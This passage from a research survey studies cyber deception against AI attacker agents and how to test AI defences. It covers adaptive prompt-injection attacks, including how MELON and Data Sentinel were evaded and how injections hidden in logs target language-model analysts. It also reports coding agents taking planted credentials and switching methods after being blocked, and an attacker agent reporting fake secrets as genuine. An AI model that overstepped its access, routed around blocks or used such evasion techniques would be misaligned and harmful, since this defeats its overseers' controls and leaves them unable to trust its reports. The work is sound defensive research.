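The researchers copied the wording from a public benchmark that developers may have trained their models on, so new wording might work better. But ARTEX also ignored NebuSec's direct instructions, so Mantis's success against older models is probably a poor guide to how it would do against current ones.

Other defences should remain more effective. Context bombs work by making the model refuse rather than obey, so this training threatens them less, although some use prompt-injection wording to make the model attend to them. Fake passwords, false reports and required form fields contain no instructions for the model to resist. Defenders probably gain more from the training than they lose, because it also protects their own language-model analysts.

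## Does deception stop attacks or only reveal them?

A decoy can fool an attacker and reveal the attack without stopping it. Sceptics argue that fixing a weakness protects a system, while a decoy only adds a warning and one more thing to maintain.

Some of the best evidence for this view comes from people who like deception. One of them is Zeltser (2026), who has watched several waves of the technology come and go and writes about it in *Is Cyber Deception a Must-Have This Time?* Zeltser has not seen any major security framework, contract or insurance policy that requires deception, so companies have usually chosen required controls over it. In 2018 an analyst at the research firm Forrester said companies' interest was lukewarm because decoys were "just something else on their network that they have to deal with". Another analyst warned in 2021 that decoys would not help a company that had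 not mastered the basics. Larger companies bought four of this analyst's five top vendors in 2021 and 2022, and some broader security products now include decoys.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) ran trials with 121 organisations and 14 suppliers, and published its first findings in December 2025. ITPro's *The NCSC touts honeypots and ‘cyber deception’ tactics* reports the NCSC's warning that badly configured decoys may miss attacks, give a false sense of security or even create openings for intruders. Decoys also need regular updates as the network changes. The NCSC still wants many more of them, and its plans include two million canaries and 200,000 simple decoys in cloud services, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Plugs Gap in Cyber-Deception Guidance*. Most participants thought deception could be valuable, but the trials produced few measures of outcomes, such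 as whether attackers did less damage.

The sceptics' advice works only for weaknesses that the defender knows about and has time to fix. Zeltser points out that AI now finds flaws faster than companies can patch them, and that a decoy can reveal an intruder who came in through an unpatched flaw.

### Decoys compared with hardening

In *Optional Traps*, the independent researcher Raditio Ghifiardi compared the two approaches on a mock service whose debugging page leaked the real key for exporting its records. In the first test, Ghifiardi put decoys elsewhere on the service, including a backup file containing a canary key. In both sessions with decoys, a model with 9.7 billion parameters, small by current standards, ignored them all, read the real key on the debugging page and exported the records within six requests, in about a minute. In the one session without decoys, it found the key but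 tried wrong export addresses until its time ran out. Three sessions can't show whether decoys help or hurt, but they show that an attacker with a working route to its goal may never look at a decoy placed beside that route.

Ghifiardi then moved the bait to where the attacker would look. An even smaller model, with 4 billion parameters, attacked three versions of the service 20 times each. Its instructions included where to look for a key and where to export the records. One version had a canary key, and when a client used that key, the service blocked the client for 15 minutes.

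| Debugging page | Sessions in which the attacker stole records | Sessions in which the service blocked the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Leaks the real key | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Removed | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Shows a canary key | 0 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

In the last session with the canary, the model tried a key that the service did not recognise and then ran out of turns.

Removing the leak was enough to prevent the theft, and the canary added only the ability to identify the attacker and cut it off. This strongly supports the sceptics, but the leak was the service's only planted weakness, and replacing a real key with a fake one also removes it, so the canary had no other attack to prevent. A fairer test would add a second weakness that the defender doesn't know about. If the attacker were equally likely to try either one first, removing the debugging page would stop no attacks, while the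 canary would cut off about half of them before they reached the second weakness.

The test also used a single invented target and one very small model. A stronger model might recognise the fake key or find a flaw that the small one missed. Even for this model, 20 failures in a row are compatible with a true success rate of up to 16%.

### Turning the warning into a response

In a further test, on Google's cloud, Ghifiardi gave the attacker a valid key at the start. When the attacker logged in to a honeypot, the alert caused the service to block that client. The service refused the attacker's next export no more than 303 milliseconds after the login began, while a legitimate client completed all 100 of its requests. This was a single run, but the alert stopped an intruder who already had a working key, which fixing the debugging page could not have done.

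*Perry* (2025) measures more directly how much the response matters. The researchers ran scripted attackers, which follow a fixed strategy, on five emulated networks. In one, modelled on the network breached at the credit agency Equifax in 2017, the attackers tried to steal 48 databases. The defender had 10 honeypots and 50 fake passwords. In one version of the defence, the decoys did nothing when the attacker touched them. In another, software on every machine detected the use of a decoy. Detection alone can't stop an attack, so the second version's improvement over the first presumably comes from the reaction that detection triggers. The simplest reactive defence in the paper restores both the decoy and the machine that contacted it to a clean state.

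One of the attackers followed each route through the network as far as it led. The table shows how much of its goal this attacker achieved on average.

| Network | No decoys | Decoys only | Decoys with detection on every machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equifax, 50 machines | 100% | 86% | 3% |
| Fuel pipeline, 45 machines | 100% | 100% | 60% |
| Office building, 20 machines | 66% | 66% | 6% |
| Star-shaped, 25 machines | 100% | 100% | 4% |
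| Chain, 25 machines | 100% | 100% | 0% |

Each figure is an average of only three trials, but most of the differences are very large. Results were similar for a second attacker, which imitated a ransomware group, except that decoys alone stopped it completely on the chain network. Decoys without a response sometimes delayed attackers. On the Equifax network, they caused a 49% delay for an attacker that imitated the original break-in, but only a 2.5% delay for one that already knew the network's layout, because it went for the databases first.

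In the same study, an AI attacker running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet directed about 90% of its commands at decoys and stole no data in 30 runs with deception. But it had succeeded in only 2 of 10 runs without deception, so this is weak evidence of how well deception works against the much stronger attackers of late 2026.

### Legitimate agents that take the bait

A company can block intruders automatically only if legitimate users rarely set off the block. Decoys have always relied on the assumption that only intruders have a reason to touch them. Ghifiardi's last tests, in which one legitimate agent shared the service with several attacking ones, cast doubt on this. In one test, the legitimate agent had the correct key in its instructions but opened the debugging page anyway. It used the canary key it found there instead, and the service blocked it. In another test, a legitimate agent running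 on the larger of the two models saw the canary key but did not use it.

These are single runs with small models, so they don't show how often this happens. Companies that monitor real networks see related behaviour. *When AI agents look like attackers* (2026), from the security software company Sophos, examines a week in June when coding agents set off the company's rules for catching intruders. Measured by the number of machines affected, 56.2% of the blocked actions involved access to passwords and other credentials. In one case, an agent tried to download the programming language Python from its official site using a method that intruders often use. After Sophos blocked that method, the agent switched to another that intruders also use.

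Those rules protect real credentials, but an agent that collects stored passwords to get a job done will probably read planted ones too. Tracebit says coding agents on engineers' laptops do read them.

Even if legitimate agents rarely touch canaries by mistake, they could cause most of the alerts. Suppose a company has 500 coding agents, and each touches a canary by mistake once in 1,000 working days. With 250 working days a year, the company would get 125 false alarms a year. If one real intrusion a year also triggers an alert, fewer than 1% of the alerts are real. A security team could still investigate an alert every other working day, but if every alert led to a lasting block, the company would keep cutting off its own staff's tools.

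Tracebit lets customers list the agents they have approved. It configures those agents to avoid canaries and marks alerts from any other agents. This should remove many of the false alarms. However, an attacker who took over an approved agent might be trusted in its place, and one who read the agent's configuration might learn how to avoid the canaries. Ghifiardi recommends responses that are narrow and easy to reverse, such as the 15-minute block on a single client.

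Some of these alarms are useful even though there is no intruder. Zeltser suggests that decoys could show when a company's own agents go beyond what they are allowed to do. A company would want to know, for example, if its agent ignored its assigned key and used one it found on a debugging page.

### Moving the attacker to a copy

Blocking an attacker reveals that the defender has noticed the attack. In the experiments with web applications full of decoys, Roh and colleagues responded less visibly by moving the attacker to a *shadow copy*, an isolated clone of the application with its own storage and a fake secret to steal.

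The preparation took 7 to 16 minutes and cost a little over $2 for a typical application. One Claude Opus 4.8 agent read the application's source code and listed up to ten places where an attack was likely. It did not know which flaw the attacker would be able to exploit. A second agent then planned decoy pages, fake services and canaries to suit the application. During an attack, a router without any AI of its own kept every visitor in one of three states:

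- *Normal.* Every visitor starts here, and the router passes its requests to the real application.
- *Suspect.* The visitor has sent text typical of an attack, such as a database command in a form, or has received five "not found" replies within 20 requests. Its requests still go to the real application.
- *Confirmed.* The visitor has used a canary, opened a decoy, or sent attack text to one of the places on the list. The router sends that request and every later one to the shadow copy.

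A visitor never moves back to an earlier state. For example, an attacker that guesses five nonexistent addresses becomes a suspect. If it then follows a hint in a web page to a fake service, the router confirms that it is an attacker. When the attacker later exploits a real flaw, it breaks into the copy.

The table shows how many real applications the attackers compromised. The last column covers the setup in which another model added decoys during the attack and the router had extra rules for confirming an attacker.

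| Attacker and targets | No deception | Planned decoys and router | Decoys also added during the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, 40 applications | 26 | 5 | 1 |
| ARTEX, the same 40 applications | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| ARTEX, 20 new applications | 15 | 0 | 0 |

The first row is the weakest evidence of success because Roh and colleagues developed the decoys using this attacker and these applications. They did not use the 20 new applications in the design. ARTEX's zero with planned decoys in the second row comes from 31 valid runs, mainly because seven others were invalid after ARTEX tried to use a prohibited web tool. None of those seven runs compromised the real application either. The decoys added during the attack made no clear difference, and the fall from 5 to 1 for Opus could be chance.

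The defence worked without making the applications harder to break into. ARTEX's exploits succeeded on the shadow copy in 61 of the 120 tasks with deception, about half. The main advantage over hardening is that the defender needs to recognise an attacker but does not need to know about the flaw.

#### Before the router confirms an attacker

The real application is exposed until the router confirms the attacker, which typically took five or six requests and less than half a minute. But the first agent's list included the part of the code with the known flaw in only 22 of 39 plans for the original applications. When the list missed it, the router still caught ARTEX because ARTEX probed widely and ran into something else. In one run, ARTEX sent more than 31,000 requests to a nonexistent address before it opened a decoy. An attacker who already knew the flaw could go straight to it and might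 need only one request.

Requests from the same attacker were also easy for the router to group, because each attacker came in through its own entrance. On the internet, an attacker who changed address would look like a new visitor, and the router would treat it as normal again.

Roh and colleagues did not compare the shadow copy with a router that simply blocks confirmed attackers, which might have protected the real applications equally well. An attacker who hasn't noticed the switch to the copy has no reason to come back from another address, but the company must run a second version of the application. Mistaking a customer for an attacker would also do more harm with a copy than with a block, because the customer could unknowingly place orders in a fake shop. The router did not confirm the harmless visitor as an attacker in any of the 117 recorded ARTEX runs with deception, but this visitor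 was a program that only followed links, without logging in, searching or uploading anything.

#### Planted secrets

The attacker may also leave with worthless data. ARTEX reported a planted secret as genuine in 30 of the 120 tasks, and in 20 of those it had no working exploit. In one run, it concluded that a leaked administrator password was a decoy because the login failed, but then reported a planted key from the same file as a real finding. An operator who trusts ARTEX's report might move on to another victim, but one who tries the key will soon discover the mistake. Claude Opus 4.8, by contrast, never submitted a planted secret in 80 runs.

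### Leaving the real application within reach

Two other systems try to distract the attacker while leaving the real target open to attack. *AgentTrap* (Wang, Yu and Sun, 2026) placed a decoy page next to a real page that had an SQL injection flaw. A language model adjusted the decoy's replies to whatever the attacker tried. Once the attacker seemed committed, the decoy requested an API key. This was meant to capture the key the attacker used to pay for its own model.

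The test covered eight attack programs, each with two models and three runs per model. The number of runs in which the attacker exploited the real page fell from 46 of 48 (95.8%) to 38 of 48 (79.2%). Five of the eight lost successes came from two programs running DeepSeek V4 Flash, the weaker of the two DeepSeek models in the test. Without those two combinations, successes fell from 41 of 42 runs to 38 of 42, a difference that could easily be chance. The decoy obtained the attacker's key in nine runs. If the defender reported the key and the model's provider cancelled it, that would stop the attacker more reliably than the distraction did, at least until the operator supplied a new key.

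*AgentSnare* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports a much better result with the real target still open. The system adds hints to a web application's pages that point to a maintenance login with no password. The login leads to a fake computer. When the attacker opens a file that doesn't exist yet, a small language model writes it, and ordinary software records every detail so that later answers stay consistent. For example, if a settings file mentions a database and an account, the attacker can go on to look for both. The researchers trained the model on the replies that best kept the attacker exploring in simulated attacks.

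They tested it with four AI attackers on 15 web applications, which makes 60 pairings, and gave the attacker three attempts at each.

| Defence | Pairings in which the attacker exploited the real application |
|---|---|
| None | 29 of 60 |
| 13 fixed decoys and planted messages | 29 of 60 |
| Cowrie, a honeypot with scripted replies | 19 of 60 |
| HoneyLLMd, a honeypot run by a language model | 13 of 60 |
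| AgentSnare | 0 of 60 |

The fixed decoys failed for much the same reason as those beside the leak in Ghifiardi's first test. The attackers ignored eight and gave up on the other five after one or two actions. AgentSnare, by contrast, took up half of the attackers' actions. It also misled them about whether they had finished the task, since 648 of their 724 claims of completion relied on evidence from the decoy.

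The results of AgentSnare and AgentTrap probably differ for several reasons. AgentSnare offers a whole computer to explore, while AgentTrap offers a single page. AgentTrap's real flaw was also so easy to exploit that nearly every undefended run succeeded, which gave the attackers little reason to look elsewhere. AgentSnare's attackers could take only 200 actions per attempt, so losing half of them to a decoy mattered a great deal. It would matter less to an operator who can pay for a longer attack.

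Wang and colleagues also tested AgentSnare against Rouxii, the attack tool that looks for honeypot fingerprints. Rouxii exploited none of the 15 applications, compared with three when there was no defence. This is encouraging, but with only three successful attacks to prevent, the test could show only a small improvement. Rouxii also had fingerprints for older honeypots but not for AgentSnare.

### What decides the outcome

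A decoy with an automatic response stops an attack if the attacker touches it before doing any damage and the response then takes effect in time. If q is the share of attacks in which the first happens, and s is the share of those in which the response works in time, then

share of attacks stopped = q × s

In Tracebit's June tests, about 96% of the attackers that gained administrator access had touched a canary first, which suggests that q can be very high. Touching a canary triggered no response, so s was zero. An automatic block that always worked would have stopped nearly all of those attacks. If a fifth of the blocked attackers got back in from another address, the share stopped would fall to about 77%. A team that needed an hour to respond would usually have been too late to stop the best models, which needed about 14 minutes. Some decoys, such as context bombs, build the response into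 the bait.

Closing the route to the real target doesn't depend on q or s, so it is the better choice for any weakness that the defender knows about and can fix. For unknown weaknesses, the defender can close the route only after detecting the attacker, by blocking the attacker or moving it to a copy. AgentSnare shows that an attack can fail even when the route stays open, but the defender then depends on the attacker's budget and on how long the attacker is fooled by the decoy.

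## How to test an AI defence when either side may be deceived

A detector's accuracy score is the share of stored examples that it classifies correctly. The people who created the stored attacks usually had no chance to respond to the detector being tested, but attackers facing a detector in use do respond. Suppose a detector catches 990 of 1,000 stored attacks, for a score of 99%. If an attacker can find out which ten got through, every later attack can copy one of them, and the detector may catch none.

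*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) tests defences against prompt injection with fixed texts, then with adaptive attacks, in which a program revises the text after seeing how the defended model reacted. On a small Qwen model, the best fixed attack on each defence succeeded 21.7% of the time on average, and the best adaptive one 41.8%. On a small Llama model, the adaptive rate was 11.5 percentage points higher than the fixed one. Some of the defences that did best against fixed texts let through up to half of the adaptive attacks.

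### Attackers that respond to the defence

*The Attacker Moves Second*, by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), is the best-known study of this kind. The researchers, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the original papers had reported that almost no attacks succeeded, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

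All the attacks repeat the same loop. The attacker proposes some texts, scores them by how the defended system reacts, keeps the best ones and uses them to propose more. The researchers ran this loop in four ways:

- *Gradient methods* calculate from the model's internal numbers which changes in wording would help most. They need full access to the model and are still unreliable.
- *Reinforcement learning* trains a language model to write attacks, rewarding it for those that score well.
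- *Search* keeps a collection of texts and has a language model write variations on the best ones.
- *People* took part in an online contest with over 500 participants.

| Defence | Method | Adaptive attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Over 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on sample prompt injections | 96% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model on sample jailbreaks | 100% |
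| PIGuard | Screens text with a separate classifier | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the model twice and compares its actions | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knew the method |

Fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against prompting defences such as Prompt Sandwiching, and 2% of the time against MetaSecAlign.

MELON shows how knowing the way a defence works can help an attacker evade it. MELON runs the model a second time, replacing the user's request with a request to summarise the same material. If the model takes the same action in both runs, the action probably came from planted text. An attacker who knew this added a note telling the model to ignore the planted instructions if it was only writing a summary, so the action appeared only in the original run.

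Another of the 12, Data Sentinel, prompts a model to repeat a secret key and ignore the suspect text. If the key is missing from the reply, the text has probably taken control of the model. Nasr and colleagues' attack got past Data Sentinel every time. It redefined the terms of the user's task rather than trying to take control, so that a model asked to judge the mood of a message sorted spam instead.

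On a selection of the tasks, the search program succeeded 69% of the time and the human contestants 100%. The human figure counts a task as broken if any contestant broke it, so a typical contestant may not have been better than the program. Even so, people may still break a defence that survives an automated attack.

The study tested whether a defence could be broken at all, and it gave the attackers a lot of computing power. When they attacked PIGuard and similar classifiers, they also saw the confidence score, which a commercial service could hide. An intruder with less time and feedback would do worse. Nasr and colleagues accept that such classifiers are still useful for blocking unsophisticated attacks.

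Work in 2026 suggests that a success rate means little without the attacker's budget. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), the most resistant model, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, withstood 87% of attacks when the attacker could query it 150 times, but only 66% at the largest budget. More capable attacking models also succeeded more often. The attack program matters too. On one set of 80 scenarios, an existing program succeeded in 2, while the researchers' own succeeded in 6 with only 25 queries to the defended model.

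In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), an attacker tried to extract secrets from a model, revising its strategy over hundreds of rounds against nine sets of defences. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A filter in ordinary software, which checked each reply before the user saw it, leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. This is encouraging for protecting secrets, since software can search a reply for a known password. A language-model analyst's verdict is harder to protect this way, because software has no list of correct verdicts to compare it with.

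### A worked example

Suppose a company has a language model that reads server logs and can block any client it classifies as hostile. The company has also planted canary passwords, and it wants to know how well the two defences together protect a customer database.

A web server's logs record the name that each visitor's browser sends, and an attacker can put an instruction to the AI analyst in that name. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (2026) tests this kind of prompt injection on three of an analyst's jobs: classifying events, summarising them and recommending a response. The study also tried a simple program in place of the language model and concluded that such programs are not an adequate substitute. The company should therefore test the model, prompt and log format that it uses.

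The test needs three versions of the network, or arms:

- *Undefended.* The known flaws are open, and there is no analyst and no canary.
- *Hardened.* The company has fixed the known flaws, and the analyst is running.
- *Hardened with canaries.* This is the same as the hardened arm, except that it contains canaries, which alert the analyst when someone uses them.

Every arm should also contain a flaw that the defending team does not know about. Otherwise hardening might stop every attack and leave none for the canaries to prevent, as happened in *Optional Traps*. The analyst should be equally able to block clients in both defended arms. If it could do so only in the arm with canaries, the test couldn't show whether the canaries or the blocking had helped.

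Each arm then faces three attackers, which use the same model and tools:

- *Unaware.* The attacker knows only its goal.
- *Warned.* Its instructions add that the network may contain decoys and that an AI may be reading the logs.
- *Adaptive.* The attacker has a description of the defence, practises on a copy and revises its methods after each failure. It does not know which passwords on the tested network are canaries, since a real defender can keep that secret.

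Test results must include how much practice the attacker had. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) gives its adaptive attacker up to ten rounds of feedback, far less than the 150 queries in the test of Gemini. Testers can also easily warn an attacker by accident. Roh and colleagues did not tell their attackers whether a honeypot was present, but their instructions in every arm advised the attackers to be sceptical of conveniently placed shortcuts.

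Here are some invented results, with 40 runs in each cell. The numbers show how often the attacker stole the real database.

| | Unaware | Warned | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 38 | 37 | 39 |
| Hardened | 24 | 20 | 30 |
| Hardened with canaries | 4 | 3 | 18 |

For the unaware attacker, the fixes and the analyst together caused the drop from 38 to 24, and the canaries caused the further drop from 24 to 4. Without the hardened arm, the company would have credited the canaries with the whole drop from 38 to 4. To separate the effect of the fixes from that of the analyst, the company could add an arm with the fixes but no analyst.

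The hardened arm contains no canaries, so the warning can only affect it by making the attacker suspicious. The drop from 24 to 20 might mean that suspicion alone prevents some thefts, but with 40 runs it could easily be chance.

The adaptive attacker commits 30 thefts in the hardened arm and the unaware attacker commits 24, which would suggest that practice helps the adaptive attacker get past the analyst. The canaries still prevent 12 thefts in 40 runs by the adaptive attacker, compared with 20 by the unaware one. The company should plan on 12 if it expects attackers to prepare.

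### Harmless users and agents

A defence that blocked everyone would stop every theft in this test, so the company also has to run harmless traffic through both defended arms and count how often the defence blocks it. The traffic should include the harmless activity most likely to look hostile, such as administrators scanning the network, backup software copying whole databases, and coding agents collecting passwords they need for a task. Some of it should run during the attacks, because picking an attacker out of a busy log is harder than judging one visitor at a time.

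Even simple traffic can reveal problems. Roh and colleagues' link-following program became a suspect in 2 of its 117 runs, both on an application with broken links, which produced the same burst of "not found" replies as an attacker guessing addresses.

*Honeyval* includes two further checks. Vero and colleagues ran ordinary functional tests on their simulated applications, because a decoy that mishandles normal requests is easy to recognise. They also counted how often their attackers mistook real applications for honeypots, to identify any that avoided traps only by suspecting everything.

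### Reading the result from the target

Testers can count thefts reliably only by checking the target itself. An attacker's report may be wrong, as when ARTEX presented planted secrets as genuine. The defender's logs may also be wrong, since an attacker can disable a honeypot such as Conpot without leaving a record. Testers can't rely on a model to judge the replies either, because some models fake compliance with harmful requests well enough to fool the usual judges.

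In the worked example, the testers could put a new random code in the real database before each run and a different one in every decoy. A theft would count only if the attacker obtained the real code. For other goals, software can check whether an administrator's password has changed or a table has disappeared. Vero and colleagues verify attacks on real applications this way. Roh and colleagues ran the same checks on both the real application and the shadow copy, so they could tell an exploit that failed from one that worked on the copy.

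The software that checks the results also needs testing. On fresh installations of 20 applications, Roh and colleagues confirmed that the real application's check always accepted the real secret and never accepted the one from the copy. Tracebit found that its scoring code had missed some completed attacks, and that some attackers had found footholds left by earlier attackers. It now starts every run with a blank environment. Nasr and colleagues checked their successful attacks by hand to make sure none had merely exploited a weakness in the scoring.

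Attackers can also succeed by cheating. Roh and colleagues discarded any run in which the attacker tried to look up exploits online, read files from another run, controlled the test's containers or passed the work to an outside agent. Real attackers can look up exploits, but a published answer would make the test much easier than an attack on an unknown flaw.

### A strong defence or a weak attacker

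An attack can fail for reasons unrelated to the defence. In one of Ghifiardi's tests for *Optional Traps*, six agents shared one copy of a model and had time for only about five turns each. In another, all 90 attempts to export records went to an address that didn't exist. The service lost no records in either test, but this is weak evidence that its defences worked.

The undefended arm guards against this mistake. Ghifiardi decided in advance that the main experiment would count only if the attacker succeeded in at least 80% of the undefended sessions. The attackers in the worked example met this threshold, with at least 37 successes in 40 runs. However, they may have succeeded through the known flaws, which the company has fixed in the other arms. The extra arm with the fixes but no analyst would show whether they can also exploit the unknown flaw.

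The testers should also record how each failed run ended.

| How the run ended | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| The analyst blocked the attacker before it reached the database | The defence worked |
| The attacker stole only decoy data and stopped | The deception worked |
| The attacker gave up with time left | The defence may have deterred it, if it rarely gives up in the undefended arm |
| The attacker ran out of time or money | The defence caused a delay at most, so the testers should repeat the run with a larger budget |
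| The model refused or the software failed | Nothing about the defence |

If doubling the budget doubles the number of thefts, the defence mainly buys time.

Attackers must also have comparable resources with and without deception. Tracebit uses the same model, provider, prompt and time limit in its control runs as in its deception runs. Roh and colleagues gave attackers 20 minutes without deception and 25 minutes with it, though a delay of two to four seconds on each deceptive reply used up part of the extra time. The longer limit favoured the attackers, so it can't explain why fewer of them succeeded against the deception.

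An adaptive attacker can fail even against a weak defence if it gets no feedback it can use to improve. *RAISED* (2026) describes a defence against prompt injection that its developers also tested with a program designed to improve its attacks through feedback. Against most combinations of model and defence, every attempt scored zero, so the scores didn't show which attempts were closer to working. The developers rightly declined to count this as evidence that the defence was robust. Testers could first try the program on a defence that others have already broken. If it fails there too, the program is too weak to test the new defence.

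### How much a run of failures proves

If an attacker's true success rate is p, the chance that it fails n times in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. A 95% interval leaves out 2.5% at each end, so its upper limit is the value of p at which n failures would have a 2.5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.025, which gives p = 1 − 0.025^(1/n)

| Runs, all failures | Upper limit on the true success rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 30.8% |
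| 20 | 16.8% |
| 30 | 11.6% |
| 100 | 3.6% |
| 368 | Just under 1% |

*Optional Traps* gives 16.1% for 20 runs because it uses an approximate formula.

These limits are higher than most people would guess from zero successes. An attacker with a true success rate of 11.6%, the limit for 30 runs, would have a 71% chance of breaking into at least one company if it attacked ten with the same defence.

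The limit also depends on which runs are counted. ARTEX compromised no real application in 51 valid runs against Roh and colleagues' planned decoys, which puts the upper limit on its success rate at 7.0%. But some of those runs were on applications that it had also failed to compromise without deception, and the decoys shouldn't be credited with protecting those. Counting only the 30 runs on applications that it had compromised without deception gives a better figure of 11.6%.

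The same formula applies to harmless visitors. Roh and colleagues' router sent none of 117 harmless visits to the shadow copy, so the true rate of such errors could be as high as 3.1%. At that rate, a service with 10,000 harmless visits a day would send 310 of them to a fake application.

Comparing two arms often takes more runs than showing that a defence works at all. Tracebit tests each technique ten times on each model. If the attacker succeeds in all ten control runs, a drop to five successes would be statistically significant by the usual test, but a drop to six would not. A tester would need about 200 runs in each arm to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the attacker's success rate from 20% to 10%.

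Testers can use fewer runs if they try the same targets with and without deception and look at the targets where the results differ. On the 20 new applications in Roh and colleagues' study, ARTEX compromised 15 without deception but not with it, and none the other way round. If deception made no difference, a split as uneven as 15 to 0 would occur about once in 16,000 experiments. But each application had only one run with deception and one without, so the study doesn't show how much the results would vary across repeated runs.

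These limits apply only to the attackers in the test, and only if the runs are independent. Running the fixed attacks on MetaSecAlign thousands of times would only have measured their 2% success rate more precisely. It would not have revealed that an adaptive attack succeeded 96% of the time. The output filter's 15,000 attacks without a leak would give an upper limit of 0.025% if they were independent, but they all came from one attacking program that learned from its own failures. A different program might find a gap that this one would never have tried.

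### Tests of AI attackers on undefended networks

Most tests of AI attackers measure how well they attack when nobody is fighting back. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs such tests on *cyber ranges*, which are simulated networks that a model must break into on its own. AISI has acknowledged that its ranges lack active defenders and penalties for setting off alerts.

AISI's hardest range so far, Zero Energy, simulates a company that does sensitive research. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) says the range has stronger security controls than an earlier one and no deliberately planted way in. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra compromised the network in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. The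 typical run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168. By the same arithmetic as before, 12 successes in 12 runs put GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate on this range at 74% or higher.

In the worked example's terms, Zero Energy is a hardened arm without an analyst or canaries. The result is strong evidence that good security design alone may not keep out the best models, and it weakens the view that hardening does most of the protecting. However, the network was easier to attack than AISI intended. Zorz (2026) notes in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that a router error let the models reach internal services without first breaking into the outer machines. AISI had also turned off a Windows feature that protects stored credentials, because it didn't work well in the simulation, and the machines lacked patches from September 2026 onwards. OpenAI's safeguards against hacking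 were off, so the result doesn't show what an ordinary customer could do with the model.

The range ran automated protection software on its machines, but no person or AI responded to incidents. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that the result therefore doesn't show whether the models could have avoided detection or stayed in the network after someone noticed them. Fifteen hours would give a security team plenty of time to act, but only if the attack set off an alarm that the team took seriously. Zero Energy also had no real users, so there was little ordinary activity for an attacker to hide in or for a defender to search through.

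A model that is good at breaking in may not be good at hiding. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* scores the two skills separately. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on simulated network attacks, up from 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 100% on finding and exploiting flaws, up from 85%. It scored 52% on evading detection, up from 51%. Irregular also found that the model could not break into fully hardened targets. This may not contradict AISI's result, because "hardened" has no fixed meaning and Zero Energy had the weaknesses just described.

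Models that suspect they are being tested may behave differently than they would in a real attack. Tracebit reports that some of its attackers recognised its AWS environment as fake.

AISI plans to test the next version of Zero Energy from two starting points, one outside the network and one inside. This will separate breaking in from moving around afterwards, but it won't measure what defenders add. To measure that, AISI could run the same network with a team that responds to alerts, then again with the same team and canaries, ending each run when the team shuts the attacker out. Comparing the two would show how many more attacks the team stops with canaries.
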